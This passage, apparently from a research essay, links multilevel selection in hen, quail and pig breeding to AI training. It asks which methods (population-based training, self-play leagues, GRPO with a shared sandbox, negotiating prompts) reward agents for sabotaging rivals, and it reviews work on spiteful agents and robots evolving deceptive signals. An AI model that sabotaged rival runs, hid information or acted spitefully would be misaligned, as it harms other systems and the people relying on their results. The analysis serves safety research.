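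Selection on relatives suits egg companies, which cage their candidate hens individually for testing. The company houses a candidate's sisters together and judges her by how long they live. One cage of sisters is a less accurate guide than a cage that includes the hen herself, but the company can add more cages. However, all full sisters in a family get the same score, so this method can't identify the best of them.

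Multilevel selection, which adds a share g of the group-mates' scores to a candidate's own, isn't in the table because its result depends on g. The covariance between a candidate's mark and its total breeding value is

[g + r + (n − 2)gr] × var(total breeding value) + (1 − g)(1 − r) × [var(A_D) + (n − 1) × cov(A_D, A_S)].

Swapping g and r leaves this expression unchanged, so counting the neighbours' scores has the same effect on it as choosing related neighbours. In the earlier example with groups of five, the variance of the total breeding value was 1.8 and the last bracket was −0.2. With g and r both at zero, the covariance is −0.2 and the average falls. Raising either one to 0.25 makes the covariance +0.30. Raising both makes it about +1.13, because one term multiplies them together. The actual gain is smaller than these figures suggest, because the response has to be divided by the standard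 deviation of the marks, which also rises with g.

The remaining rule is to estimate every candidate's direct and social effects and select on the total breeding value. Ellen and colleagues say that no other rule applied to the same groups can do better if the estimates are accurate. But accurate estimates require records from roughly 250 to 500 groups, ideally with two families in each. Single-family groups are best for selection, but the direct and social effects can't be separated if every group holds only one family.

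Some breeders have been measuring social effects without meaning to. Companies often test a rooster by keeping his daughters together in small cages. Ellen and colleagues point out that his rating then includes the daughters' effects on each other.

### Quail caged with half-siblings

*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* describes a later quail trial that is the best test of caging relatives together. The researchers selected two lines for weight at 43 days, using the same standard statistical method for both. Each cage held sixteen birds, which all had the same father in one line and all had different fathers in the other. Each cage had a feeder 15 centimetres long and received 240 grams of feed once a day, which was enough if the birds wasted none. A bird that died before weighing counted as weighing zero, so the researchers were selecting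 for survival as well as growth.

Over eighteen rounds of selection, each lasting about a fifth of a generation, birds caged with half-siblings gained 1.30 grams per round and those caged with strangers gained 0.13. The standard errors were 0.31 and 0.40, so the gain among strangers could easily be zero. In the second half of the experiment, 6.6% of the birds caged with half-siblings died, compared with 8.5% of the others. There was apparently only one line of each kind, so chance may have contributed to these differences, but both gains were close to what the theory predicted (1.8 and 0.1 grams).

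Caging relatives together helped by raising r and also g, although nobody had changed the scoring. The statistical method uses relatives' records to help evaluate each bird, so when the relatives are also its cage-mates, the cage-mates' scores in effect get a weight of about 0.23, compared with zero for birds caged with strangers.

The researchers also corrected the earlier genetic estimates for this population, because shared cage conditions had probably distorted them. The corrected response term for strangers is 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, whereas the old one was −48.8. Individual selection among strangers should therefore have had almost no effect on the birds' weight, rather than reducing it. The variance of the total breeding value is about 223, so this kind of selection could use almost none of the useful variation.

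With these estimates, if cage-mates are at least half-siblings, a group weight (g) of 0.2 gives nearly the same response as full group selection. If cage-mates are unrelated, the same weight gives more than half that response, and g must be about 0.8 to come close to it.

Muir's earlier line of quail, selected on total breeding value, gained 0.52 grams per round, less than half as much as the birds caged with kin. In the ProSocial World interview, he attributes the smaller gain to the difficulty of estimating social effects accurately. He may be right, but the earlier birds also lived with strangers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the choice of cage-mates.

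### Hamilton's rule for a hen that doesn't peck

Evolutionary biologists reached similar conclusions by asking how helpful behaviour could survive natural selection. Under Hamilton's rule, which covers both help and spite, an act can spread if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost (rb > c). The difference rb − c is the act's effect on what Hamilton called inclusive fitness, which counts a relative's offspring in proportion to relatedness.

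A hen who doesn't peck helps her cage-mates. Suppose a hen who inherits restraint lays two fewer eggs than a pecker would, and each of her three cage-mates lays one more. If breeding success depends on each hen's own eggs, restraint spreads only when 3r > 2, where r is the relatedness between cage-mates, so r must be above two-thirds. Full sisters have an r of 0.5, so restraint would not spread among them, even though it would raise every cage's output.

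On a farm, however, the breeder decides how many offspring an animal has, as Ellen (2009), in *Genetics of survival in cannibalistic laying hens*, points out. Suppose the breeder adds a share g of the cage-mates' eggs to each hen's mark. The three eggs that restraint saves now return 3g to the restrained hen, so her cost falls from 2 to 2 − 3g. Each cage-mate's mark still rises by one, because the eggs saved by the other two cage-mates cancel the two that the restrained hen gave up. Restraint then spreads if

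3r > 2 − 3g, or r + g > 2/3.

With full sisters, a g of 0.2 is enough. With strangers, g has to exceed two-thirds.

### The Price equation

The other account divides the same change into what happens between groups and what happens within them. It uses an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. If p is the share of restrained hens, and hens breed true and leave chicks in proportion to their eggs, then

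change in p = (covariance between cages + average covariance within cages) / average eggs per hen.

The covariance between cages is positive if cages with more restrained hens lay more eggs per hen. The covariance within cages is negative if restrained hens lay fewer eggs than the peckers beside them.

In a hypothetical flock housed four to a cage, a hen lays 10 eggs if nobody pecks. Each pecker lays two more eggs herself and causes each of her cage-mates to lay one fewer. In a cage with three non-peckers and one pecker, the non-peckers lay 9 each and the pecker lays 12, for a total of 39. In a cage with one non-pecker and three peckers, the non-pecker lays 7 and the peckers lay 10 each, for a total of 37. The first cage lays more in total, but in both cages each pecker lays three more eggs than each non-pecker. If the same eight hens are caged by type instead, the non-peckers lay 10 each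 and the peckers lay 9 each.

| Change in the share of restrained hens, in percentage points | Mixed cages | Sorted cages |
|---|---|---|
| Between cages | +0.66 | +2.63 |
| Within cages | −5.92 | 0 |
| Total | −5.26 | +2.63 |

Sorting helps because it makes the cages differ more and leaves no differences within them. A breeder can remove the loss within cages without sorting by giving every hen in a cage the same number of chicks. The share of restrained hens then rises by 0.66 points even in the mixed cages. Breeding only from the better cage would raise that share from 50% to 75% in one step.

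Selecting whole cages may not remove the loss entirely when pecking kills. A dead hen leaves no chicks, so killers may make up a larger share of a chosen cage's survivors than they did of the original group.

Hamilton's rule gives the same totals. In the mixed cages, restrained hens and peckers have the same number of restrained cage-mates on average, so r is zero. In the sorted cages, r is one. The change equals the trait's variance (0.25) times 3r − 2, divided by the average of 9.5 eggs. That comes to −5.26 points in the mixed cages and +2.63 in the sorted ones.

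### Do the two accounts differ?

Ellen regards kin selection and multilevel selection as the same process, and cites several theorists who agree. On this view, researchers can use whichever is more convenient. The dispute has lasted partly because group selection had a bad reputation. In the 1960s its critics argued that it works only in small, closely related groups that exchange few members, and only if the losing groups die out. Many biologists still think these conditions are rare in nature.

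Others object that two calculations can give the same total without giving the same explanation. If hens are kept in single cages on two racks, and one rack happens to hold the better layers, Price's equation attributes part of the change to selection between racks, even though no hen has affected another. Contextual analysis, a statistical method, avoids this by testing whether the group's average trait still predicts an individual's success after accounting for the individual's own trait. It doesn't in the rack example, but it may when hens share a cage and can affect each other.

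*Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* defends group selection on these grounds and denies that it is mathematically equivalent to inclusive fitness. In one study it cites, the survival of wild jewelweed plants depended on both their own traits and their group's, while one kind of seed production depended only on the plants' own traits. Across 21 field studies that used contextual analysis, selection on individuals and selection on groups sometimes acted in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions.

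Contextual analysis also has an awkward case. If a breeder keeps the best hen from each cage, every cage contributes equally, but a hen's chance of being kept still depends on her cage-mates. The method counts that as selection at the group level. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call group selection.

The review's main evidence is a count of 280 supporting studies, which is less informative than it looks. The reviewers found 414 empirical papers in their main search, then dropped 166 that called group selection only a possible or plausible explanation. They consider this strict and believe 280 is an underestimate, but leaving out the hesitant papers makes the evidence look more uniform. The count also can't show how often researchers looked for group selection and failed to find it, and the reviewers themselves expect a publication bias towards positive results. They counted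 a study as support merely if it measured selection at more than one level, even if the individual level mattered more. And 180 of the studies are experiments, many of which imposed group selection and so show that populations can respond to it, not that it is common in nature.

Someone designing a selection programme doesn't need to settle most of this. Biologists argue about whether the right conditions occur in nature, but Muir told Wilson that a breeder can create them by choosing the size and membership of each group and which animals mate. Both accounts also predict the same response to a given choice of g and r.

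The causal question does matter in one respect. If the candidates don't affect each other at all, scoring groups of unrelated candidates only blurs individual differences. For the same selection intensity, groups of n reduce the response to selection by a factor of √n, so groups of four give half the progress of individual selection and groups of sixteen give a quarter. A team reward for AI agents that never interact would be noisy for the same reason.

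### Slow progress and inbreeding

Group selection among unrelated individuals is often slow, even when social effects are large. Muir said in the interview that it "does not work very well" in randomly formed groups, though it doesn't make things worse. Wade's flour beetles, however, responded quickly even though he had formed the groups at random.

Using families speeds up the response, but a breeder who keeps or rejects families whole soon has only a few left. The remaining animals become inbred, which weakens them, and useful genes disappear by chance, which limits later progress. Commercial chickens have already lost much of the genetic diversity of their ancestors. The quail researchers prefer a small weight on the group because breeders can then select good individuals from more families. Ellen and colleagues recommend combining group selection with methods that limit inbreeding.

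### Six generations in a commercial flock

The gains in Muir's hens came from an experimental flock. Ellen and colleagues report an attempt to reduce cannibalism within a breeding company's normal operations. The candidates for breeding lived alone, and the breeders judged them by the survival of relatives that had intact beaks and lived in small family cages.

| Generation | Selected line compared with control | Selected line compared with a line bred for low survival |
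|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13 days | +29 days |
| 5 | −12 days | +28 days |
| 6 | +19 days | +26 days |

The consistent gap between the high and low lines is good evidence that selection changed survival. But the gain over the control, which is what matters to a farmer, was small and unreliable. The researchers had expected a gain of only one to five days per generation, because they had to mate the birds before most of the deaths had happened. The chosen parents were between 0.09 and 0.52 standard deviations above average, whereas the predictions for crossbred hens assumed a full standard deviation.

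According to the 2014 review, generations two to four had no control group, but Ellen's thesis compares the second generation with a control group. In that comparison, 74.6% of the control hens survived, and no hatch of selected hens did better than 72.7%. The selected hens had older mothers, and fewer of their eggs hatched (43% against 65%), so the comparison may have been unfair to them. Conditions also mattered a great deal, as survival differed by 20% between two locations that housed birds of the same generation.

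In the first generation, the hens selected for survival began laying later. By 24 weeks of age they had laid about 11 to 13 eggs per cage, compared with about 13.5 in the low-survival line. Ellen suggests that breeding companies may have unintentionally increased cannibalism by selecting for early laying. One generation is weak evidence for that, but it illustrates how selecting for survival can worsen another trait that breeders value.

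### Gentle animals among strangers

Muir also told Wilson about a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, that used group selection and saw rapid improvements in welfare. New owners then bought the company and dropped the group-selected lines, calling them "a bunch of pacifists" because other pigs beat them up when the two kinds were mixed. This is Muir's recollection, without figures, but the outcome is easy to explain. Selecting whole pens favors pigs that treat their pen-mates well. It doesn't favor the ability to withstand aggressive outsiders if the pigs never meet any during testing. Likewise, the restrained hens in the example lay 10 eggs each when caged together, but a single one caged with three peckers lays 7.

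Animals may also learn or inherit a tendency to treat relatives better than strangers. Ellen warns that testing hens in family cages could then improve their behaviour towards sisters without improving it towards the unrelated hens they will live with on a farm. But she thinks hens have little chance to learn who their sisters are, because companies hatch eggs in large incubators and mix the chicks. Pigs grow up with their litter-mates, and those in pens of full siblings grew 15 grams a day faster than those in pens of unrelated pigs, though recognising siblings is only one possible reason.

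Camerlink's experiment with pigs bred for better social effects suggests that the benefits can be narrow even without family pens. These pigs fought less than the other pigs when they rejoined familiar pen-mates after a day apart, but were just as aggressive when they first met strangers.

### Tests too mild to show the harm

Selection can act only on differences that appear during testing. That may be why family selection failed in Craig's 1982 trial with trimmed hens but worked in Muir's programme. Muir's harsher test exposed the violent families, but many hens died in it during the early generations.

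Testing in small cages could hide harm in a similar way. Ellen and colleagues cite a study of four group sizes in which aggressive pecking increased with group size. When they wrote their review, nobody had yet tried to select against such harm in large flocks, and nobody knew whether the families that do best in small cages would also do best in large flocks.

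## Which AI training methods give a candidate a reason to harm its rivals?

Unlike hens in a shared cage, two programs can affect each other's scores only if an engineer gives them a way to. Four questions help show whether a training method rewards harm. Can candidates change each other's scores? Is each candidate scored relative to its rivals, and if so, how many? Are the rivals copies of one another? Can harmful behaviour pass to the next generation? If the answer to the first question is no, sabotage can't help a candidate get selected, whatever the other answers are.

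### Tournament and truncation selection

Many evolutionary methods choose parents by tournament or truncation selection. In a tournament, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and lets the best of them reproduce. In truncation selection, it ranks the whole population and breeds from the highest-ranked candidates. Jaderberg and colleagues tried both when they introduced population-based training. In their tournament, each network picks another at random and copies it if it has a higher score. Under truncation, each network in the bottom fifth copies a random one from the top fifth.

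Neither rule lets candidates affect each other, but the rule determines which candidates would benefit from harming others if they could. In a population of 40 under truncation, the eight lowest-ranked networks copy the eight highest. The network ranked ninth could become a parent by pushing the eighth below it, and the one ranked 33rd could keep its own weights by pushing the 32nd below it. A network in the middle would gain nothing by harming others.

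A tournament of two gives every network a small reason to harm others, because any rival might be the one it has to beat. With 40 networks, a particular victim is that rival in only one draw out of 39, so by the b/(N − 1) rule, harm is worthwhile only if it lowers the victim's score by more than 39 times as much as the harmer's. The incentive is much stronger if the algorithm stages a match between two candidates and copies the winner. The victim is then always the competitor, so harm is worthwhile whenever it lowers the victim's score more than the harmer's.

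### Population-based training with separate workers

In the original form of population-based training, each worker trains its own network in its own copy of the task. In video games, a worker's score is its average reward over its last ten episodes. Workers can read each other's scores, weights and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), but they never play together. The experiments used populations of 10 to 80 workers for games and 32 for English-to-German translation.

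Whether a network copies another or gets copied depends only on how it ranks against the others, and copying its weights also copies its learned habits. But networks can't lower each other's rewards, so sabotage gives them no advantage under this method.

One of their experiments did put opponents together. Each of 45 workers trained a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. The two networks have opposed goals, but neither can replace the other. A separate classifier scores the images, and a worker that copies a better one copies both of its networks. This is group selection with groups of two, so a network that wrecked its partner's training would be replaced along with it.

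### Agents that share a game

Population-based training works differently when the agents play each other. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents on capture the flag, in which two teams of two try to take each other's flags and can tag opponents. The system fills every match from the same 30 agents, favouring players of similar skill, and rates them by Elo. It periodically picks two agents and estimates the chance that a team of copies of the first would beat a team of copies of the second. If that chance is too low, the system replaces the first agent's weights with the second's.

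Every opponent an agent tags is therefore also a competitor for its place, and so is its teammate. But an agent doesn't benefit from deliberately losing a match to hurt its teammate, because both of them lose rating points and both opponents gain them.

The imaginary cloned teams never play a match. The estimate assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its players' ratings, which come from mixed teams. An agent that only attacks and relies on its teammates to defend could keep a good rating even if two copies of it would play badly together. A real match between cloned teams would reveal this weakness, just as housing hens with their sisters reveals pecking.

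Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 agents in a similar way on simulated football. They turned off physical contact between players, so an agent could win the ball but couldn't foul anyone. They did this to avoid complicated contact rules and because they found it made matches more dynamic, but it also removed one way to harm a rival. As with win rates, the population's average Elo rating would stay the same even if every agent got worse at football.

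In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) used two methods to train populations of eight agents to play the shooting game Doom. In one, the agents fought scripted opponents and were selected by total kills. In the other, they fought duels with each other, and an agent got credit only for outscoring its opponent. An agent leading a duel by three kills to two could spend the rest of the match guarding the health packs, so that neither player scored again, and still get full credit. Selection by total kills would count against this strategy.

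In the duels, an agent copies the best agent if its own win rate is less than half the best agent's. The system draws opponents at random from the eight agents, so each accounts for about an eighth of an agent's matches. An agent that went from never beating the best agent to beating it 40% of the time would raise its own win rate by five points and lower the best agent's by five. This would lower the win rate it needs to keep its own weights by 2.5 points. The same number of extra wins against a weak agent would not change that threshold.

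In these games, agents can inherit both a way of playing and the numbers that determine how much reward each kind of event brings while they learn. In Doom, one of those events is killing an opponent. When a capture-the-flag agent copies another, each inherited reward has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. Five increases would multiply a reward by about 2.5. If agents with a larger reward for hurting opponents win more matches, that reward can spread, and their descendants will learn to hurt opponents more readily.

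Copying also makes the agents more alike, but this may do little to restrain harm, because relatedness counts only similarity beyond the population's average. If all 30 agents descend from one ancestor and the system draws opponents at random, an agent's opponents are no more like it than its other rivals are. Matching agents by skill may change this slightly, since two that recently shared a parent probably play about equally well.

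### Self-play and leagues

In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its own earlier versions. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang et al., 2021) describes how the method changed across DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo improved one of its networks by playing it against previous versions. AlphaGo Zero kept the better network after each round of training. AlphaZero kept updating a single network, so its training had no rival candidates competing for a place.

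Playing against copies of itself restrains a network from harm only if the scoring includes what the copies lose. Clones are supposed to have the strongest reason for restraint, but a network still learns to beat an exact copy of itself because the learning rule, as in Gathering, treats the other player as part of the environment. Suppose an action gains one player two points and makes the other lose three. The rule counts only the two-point gain, so the network becomes more likely to repeat the action, even though it is playing both sides. A breeder who put copies of each candidate network on both sides and compared total scores would count a loss of one point.

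AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of several kinds of agent. DeepMind (2019) explains that main agents try to beat everyone, while exploiters look for weaknesses in others, like a friend who practises particular strategies to help a player improve. According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), the agents regularly add frozen copies of themselves to the league as opponents. Defeat does not affect a frozen copy, because it no longer learns or reproduces. After adding a copy, the exploiters can return to their starting weights. What they learned about hurting the main agents then remains only in the frozen copy, which other agents use for practice.

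Some leagues have a limited number of places. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a fixed-size pool of players, whose Elo ratings depend on results and winning margins. A strong player could raise its rating by beating others in the pool heavily. But the pool only supplies opponents, and the learning agent continues from its own weights whatever its rating. Harming rivals could therefore earn a player a place in the pool, but it wouldn't make later agents inherit that player's weights.

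### Programs, prompts and agent designs

AlphaEvolve edits existing programs much as the route planner's system does. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026) describes two later systems, ShinkaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, as evolving programs against a task metric. As with the route planner, a program gains nothing by harming its rivals unless one run can affect another. A program that could write to the files holding its rivals' scores would have an interaction channel that its designers never intended.

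*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolves whole agent designs, meaning code that organises several language-model agents into a team. The system tests each design separately on standard benchmarks and groups similar designs into clusters. In the version that selects only for capability, it breeds from the best design in each cluster. This resembles breeding from the best hen in each cage, but the designs never interact, so none can gain by harming another. The agents inside a design do interact, but the benchmark scores their joint answer, so an agent that hindered its teammates would lower their shared score.

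Chong and colleagues do let candidates affect each other. The candidates are twelve prompts for the same language model, and they negotiate in pairs over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. Each side has private values for the three, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The system ranks the prompts by their average score against others in the population, with the best ranked first. It then removes some at random, each with a probability proportional to its rank number. In the first draw, the lowest prompt has a 15% chance of removal and the highest about 1%. Unlike truncation, this rule rewards every move up the ranking, so prompts anywhere in the population could gain by pushing a rival below them.

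A candidate could harm a rival by refusing a deal. In a test situation from the paper, the opponent's final offer is worth 20 points out of 100 to the candidate. Suppose the opponent would get the other 80. If the candidate refuses, it loses 20 points and the opponent loses 80. Among twelve prompts, this lowers the average score of the other eleven by only about 7 points (80/11), so the candidate falls further behind that average than if it had accepted. Among four prompts, the average of the other three drops by about 27 points (80/3), so refusing would improve the candidate's relative score.

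Prompts also pass on less of their behaviour than programs do. When a language model rewrote one prompt to behave more like another, the behaviour changed only about a third as much as the researchers had asked for. Adding short rules taken from the other prompt's behaviour worked better. An uncompromising approach to negotiation would therefore spread more easily in a system that adds rules than in one that rewrites prompts from scratch.

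*PopuLoRA* (2026) trains a population of language models as teachers and students. The teachers earn rewards for setting problems that are hard for the student they face, and the students earn rewards from a program that checks their answers. A teacher therefore benefits from lowering its student's score, but this doesn't remove a competitor as long as teachers compete for places only with other teachers.

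### Answers to the same prompt

Much language model training now uses reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. In the best-known method, group relative policy optimisation, the model answers a question, say, eight times, and each answer receives a reward, such as the share of tests that its code passes. To compute an answer's advantage, training subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's own and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) likewise collects a group of answers to each question and computes an advantage from their rewards.

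The candidates here are attempts rather than networks, and each is scored relative to the average of the other seven. This is harmless if the attempts run separately. The average then reflects how hard the problem was, and an attempt can't change it, so it can improve its score only by earning more reward itself.

A shared sandbox would change this. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a model can run code. If all eight attempts used the same one, an attempt could delete another's files or use up a limited service that the others needed. Suppose it gave up c of its own reward to take b from one other attempt in a group of G. Its reward minus the group average would change by

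−c + (b + c)/G,

which is positive when b/(G − 1) > c. This is the same condition as for hens in a small flock. With eight attempts, losing 0.05 to take 0.5 from another raises the attempt's relative result by about 0.02, while the group's average reward falls by about 0.07. With sixteen attempts, the same sabotage would lower its relative result.

All eight attempts come from the same weights, but this does not remove the incentive for sabotage. Training compares the attempts with each other, so a victim's loss makes the saboteur look better instead of counting against the model they share. The update then makes sabotage more likely in every later attempt. If training compared each attempt with a fixed standard, sabotage that hurts the saboteur's own result would bring no benefit, but taking more than a fair share of a limited resource still could. The calculation shows only that an incentive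 would exist. The model would also have to try the sabotage at least once before training could reinforce it.

### The methods compared

| Method | Can candidates change each other's scores? | Is the score relative, and over how many rivals? | Are rivals copies of one another? | Can harm pass on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament or truncation selection, candidates tested apart | No | Yes, over the few drawn or the whole population | Some share a recent parent | Yes |
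| Population-based training, separate workers | No | Yes, among 10 to 80 workers | More alike after copying | Yes, in the weights |
| Capture the flag | Yes | Yes, Elo among 30 agents | More alike after copying | Yes, in weights and rewards |
| Football | Yes, but not by fouls | Yes, Elo among 32 agents | More alike after copying | Yes, in weights and often rewards |
| Doom duels | Yes | Yes, win rate among 8 agents | More alike after copying | Yes, in weights and rewards |
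| AlphaZero's self-play | Yes, but there is no rival candidate | Yes, against one opponent | Yes | Yes, through learning |
| AlphaStar's league | Yes, but frozen players have no places to lose | Yes, against a pool of opponents | Some are earlier versions | Yes in main agents; exploiters can start again |
| Search over programs or agent designs | No, unless files leak | Task score, often ranked against others | Many share code | Yes, in the code |
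| Negotiating prompts | Yes | Yes, ranked among 12 prompts | Same model, different prompts | Partly, depending on how prompts merge |
| Answers to one prompt, run apart | No | Yes, against the group's average | Same weights | Yes, through the update |
| Answers to one prompt, shared sandbox | Yes | Yes, against the group's average | Same weights | Yes, through the update |

Of the methods scientists have used, the shared games and the negotiating prompts most resemble breeding from the best laying hens in a mixed flock. The Doom duels combine a small population with direct combat, so they give an agent more reason to hold back a particular rival than capture the flag does.

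### When harm is the task

In a two-player game such as chess or Go, the goal is to make the opponent lose, so an agent that takes its opponent's queen is doing what its designers asked. The concern in such games is that selection could worsen traits the score doesn't measure, as happened with the Aosta cows, whose udder health declined as they got better at winning fights.

Harm to rivals is a side effect when a candidate could do the task well without it. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. People enter programs in a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, and a program occasionally gets the chance to secretly remove 100 points from its opponent's score without lowering its own. If entrants are paid according to their points, a program gains nothing by removing its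 opponent's. If the organiser rewards the top-ranked entrants, the program should always remove them, and should even give up a little of its own score to get the chance.

Oesterheld thinks the incentive to harm rivals matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, but could matter more in complex games. The incentive also weakens as more programs enter, unless only two of them have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other.

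Changing the scoring rule can help distinguish harm that is part of the task from harm that benefits an agent only because it is scored against its rivals. A Doom agent selected on total kills still has to shoot its opponents, whereas guarding health packs to protect a lead is useful only when the score is relative. Agents can also behave aggressively for reasons other than competition. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a racing agent against its own earlier versions and 20 fixed opponents. Four of those opponents had learned only to complete fast laps and had no awareness of other racers. The researchers included them as a source of aggressive, high-risk racing. An agent that can't take others into account may endanger them without gaining anything.

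### Does competitive training produce spiteful agents?

A method that rewards harmful behaviour might also produce an agent with a lasting disposition to harm others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that during human evolution, competition plausibly favoured aggression, vengefulness, deception and spite towards outsiders, so competitive training could favour them in AI systems. According to the report, this could happen when developers select systems by their performance relative to others, or when systems have opposed goals, such as controlling the same limited resource.

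*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes in more detail how training might produce spiteful agents, which want to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This is a stronger condition than harming a rival at a cost to one's own score. If training keeps only the highest scorer, an agent can improve its chances by lowering everyone else's scores. An agent that wants to win and one that wants to hurt its opponents may then behave identically, so selection favors neither. Their behavior would differ later, when hurting others no longer helps an agent win.

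The other routes to spite they describe don't depend on ranking. A reputation for spite can make others give way, as in the game of chicken, where a driver who seems willing to crash can make the other swerve. An agent might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Or it might learn to threaten a punishment so severe that nobody ever provokes it. The agent then never has to carry out the threat during training, so nothing selects against threats that are too harsh.

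They also suggest that selecting groups by their performance relative to other groups could encourage hostility towards outsiders. In capture the flag, for example, teammates win or lose together against another team, so selection could favour agents that help their teammates and harm their opponents.

Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities for whether such a motive lasts. Motives that form early in training might become the agent's final goals, so early competition could have lasting effects. Or only the final training objective and the network's built-in tendencies might matter, so later training could undo the effects of earlier competition. They say it is very unclear how an AI system's goals depend on its training environment, and that they would consider spite less worth working on if developers proved unlikely to train systems in ways that favour it.

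The comparison with human evolution is also weaker evidence than it first seems. Macé and colleagues note that a general desire to seriously harm others is rare in people. Vengefulness and hostility towards outsiders are much more common. If human evolution is a guide, competition is more likely to produce agents with these conditional forms of hostility than agents that harm everyone they meet.

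One objection to both papers is that in most AI training, candidates never interact. Hammond and colleagues themselves note that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, and that the main selection pressure on the most powerful ones comes from gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's weights to improve its training score. They also say that nobody has properly tested whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict than rewarding absolute performance.

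The reply works well for separate workers, program searches and answers generated separately, because a candidate in these setups has no rival to harm. It is weaker for future systems. *PopuLoRA* and the negotiating prompts, both from 2026, bring language models into contact during training. Gradient descent doesn't prevent harm either, since agents can learn to harm rivals without any selection among networks, and a shared sandbox could reward that behavior directly.

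Agents can also first come into contact with their rivals after training. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers and users replace systems that perform poorly in use, and expect that this selection could become more important. Suppose four companies run trading agents in the same market, and each keeps the version of its agent whose profit exceeds the competitors' average by the most. Even if nobody rewarded harm during training, an agent that damages one of its three rivals improves its lead if the victim loses more than three times what the attack costs the attacker.

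## What happened when robots and game-playing agents were selected on their own scores?

Robots suit this question better than hens because a researcher can clone them, group them with copies or strangers, and switch off the ways they affect one another. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues did all three in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), using colonies of ten small robots that moved on tracks.

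### Robots that lit up away from the food

Each colony of ten robots searched a three-metre square arena that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but attracting others to the food reduced a robot's chances of scoring, because only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

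A neural network with 30 connections steered each robot and controlled its light. The robot's genes fixed the strength of each connection for life, so the robot could not learn. The researchers bred 1,000 simulated robots at a time for 500 generations. Under individual selection, they bred from the 200 highest-scoring robots, and under group selection, from every member of the 20 best colonies. They filled each new colony with ten clones or ten unrelated robots. They ran each combination 20 times and ran controls with the blue lights disabled.

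| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Signals that evolved | Colony score compared with lights disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food (12 runs) or near poison (8 runs) | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Strangers | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Strangers | Best individuals | Away from food (all 20 runs) | Lower |

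In the last condition, robots in 17 of the 20 runs still moved towards blue light, although it tended to come from places away from the food. The researchers suggest that early robots flashed at random, and because they gathered at the food, more blue light came from there. Robots that approached blue light would then have found food faster and become more common. Once most robots approached blue light, one that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food.

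Selection is the remaining explanation for the misleading signals, since learning can't explain them and the scoring didn't directly reward them. Each robot's score was its own time at the food minus its time at the poison. The harm also disappeared when the researchers changed any one of the theory's conditions: the relatedness of the colony, the level of selection, or the channel between robots. But the harm was probably selfish rather than spiteful, because misleading nine colony-mates hardly changes a robot's rank among 1,000, while keeping a place free at the food raises its own score.

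Even these colonies became much better at foraging over the 500 generations. Without the controls, the researchers would have seen the improvement but not that the lights had limited it.

Group selection had drawbacks too. With the lights disabled, colonies of unrelated robots selected as whole colonies scored lowest of all, as expected if a colony's average is a poor measure of any one of its ten members. Group selection among clones did not always produce the best signal either. Colonies that signalled food averaged 259.6 points and those that signalled poison averaged 197.0, yet none switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signals or its response would have disrupted a system that already worked.

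### Hiding the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined the harmful combination of strangers and individual selection more closely. They first made every robot flash half the time, at random. After the second generation, blue light was always stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, robots were reliably attracted to blue light. This supports the first half of the earlier explanation.

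The researchers then let the robots' use of the light evolve. Blue light was most informative about the food's direction at generation 16, then became less so until generation 46, as robots stopped lighting up, especially near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, though 11.2% lit up there more than half the time.

Mitri and colleagues think some signalling survived because hiding the light became less worthwhile. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up at the food attracted fewer competitors. The evidence for this is modest, since the correlation between robots' response to light and the pressure to hide it averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Mutation also kept some signalling going. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, robots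 lit up near food a third less often at the end.

These results suggest that selection in the 2007 experiment may have favoured hiding the food rather than actively misleading competitors. Floreano and colleagues measured signalling as the frequency of lighting up near food minus the frequency near poison, so a robot gets a negative score if it lights up more at the poison, but also if it merely goes dark at the food. The misleading light elsewhere may have been left over from the random flashing. That light still harmed the colonies, because robots that only hid the food would have left each other no worse off than robots without lights.

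Something similar happens in bacteria that coordinate by releasing signal molecules. In the selection experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, populations with lower relatedness evolved weaker signalling and made less of an enzyme that the signals control.

### Robots that stopped helping

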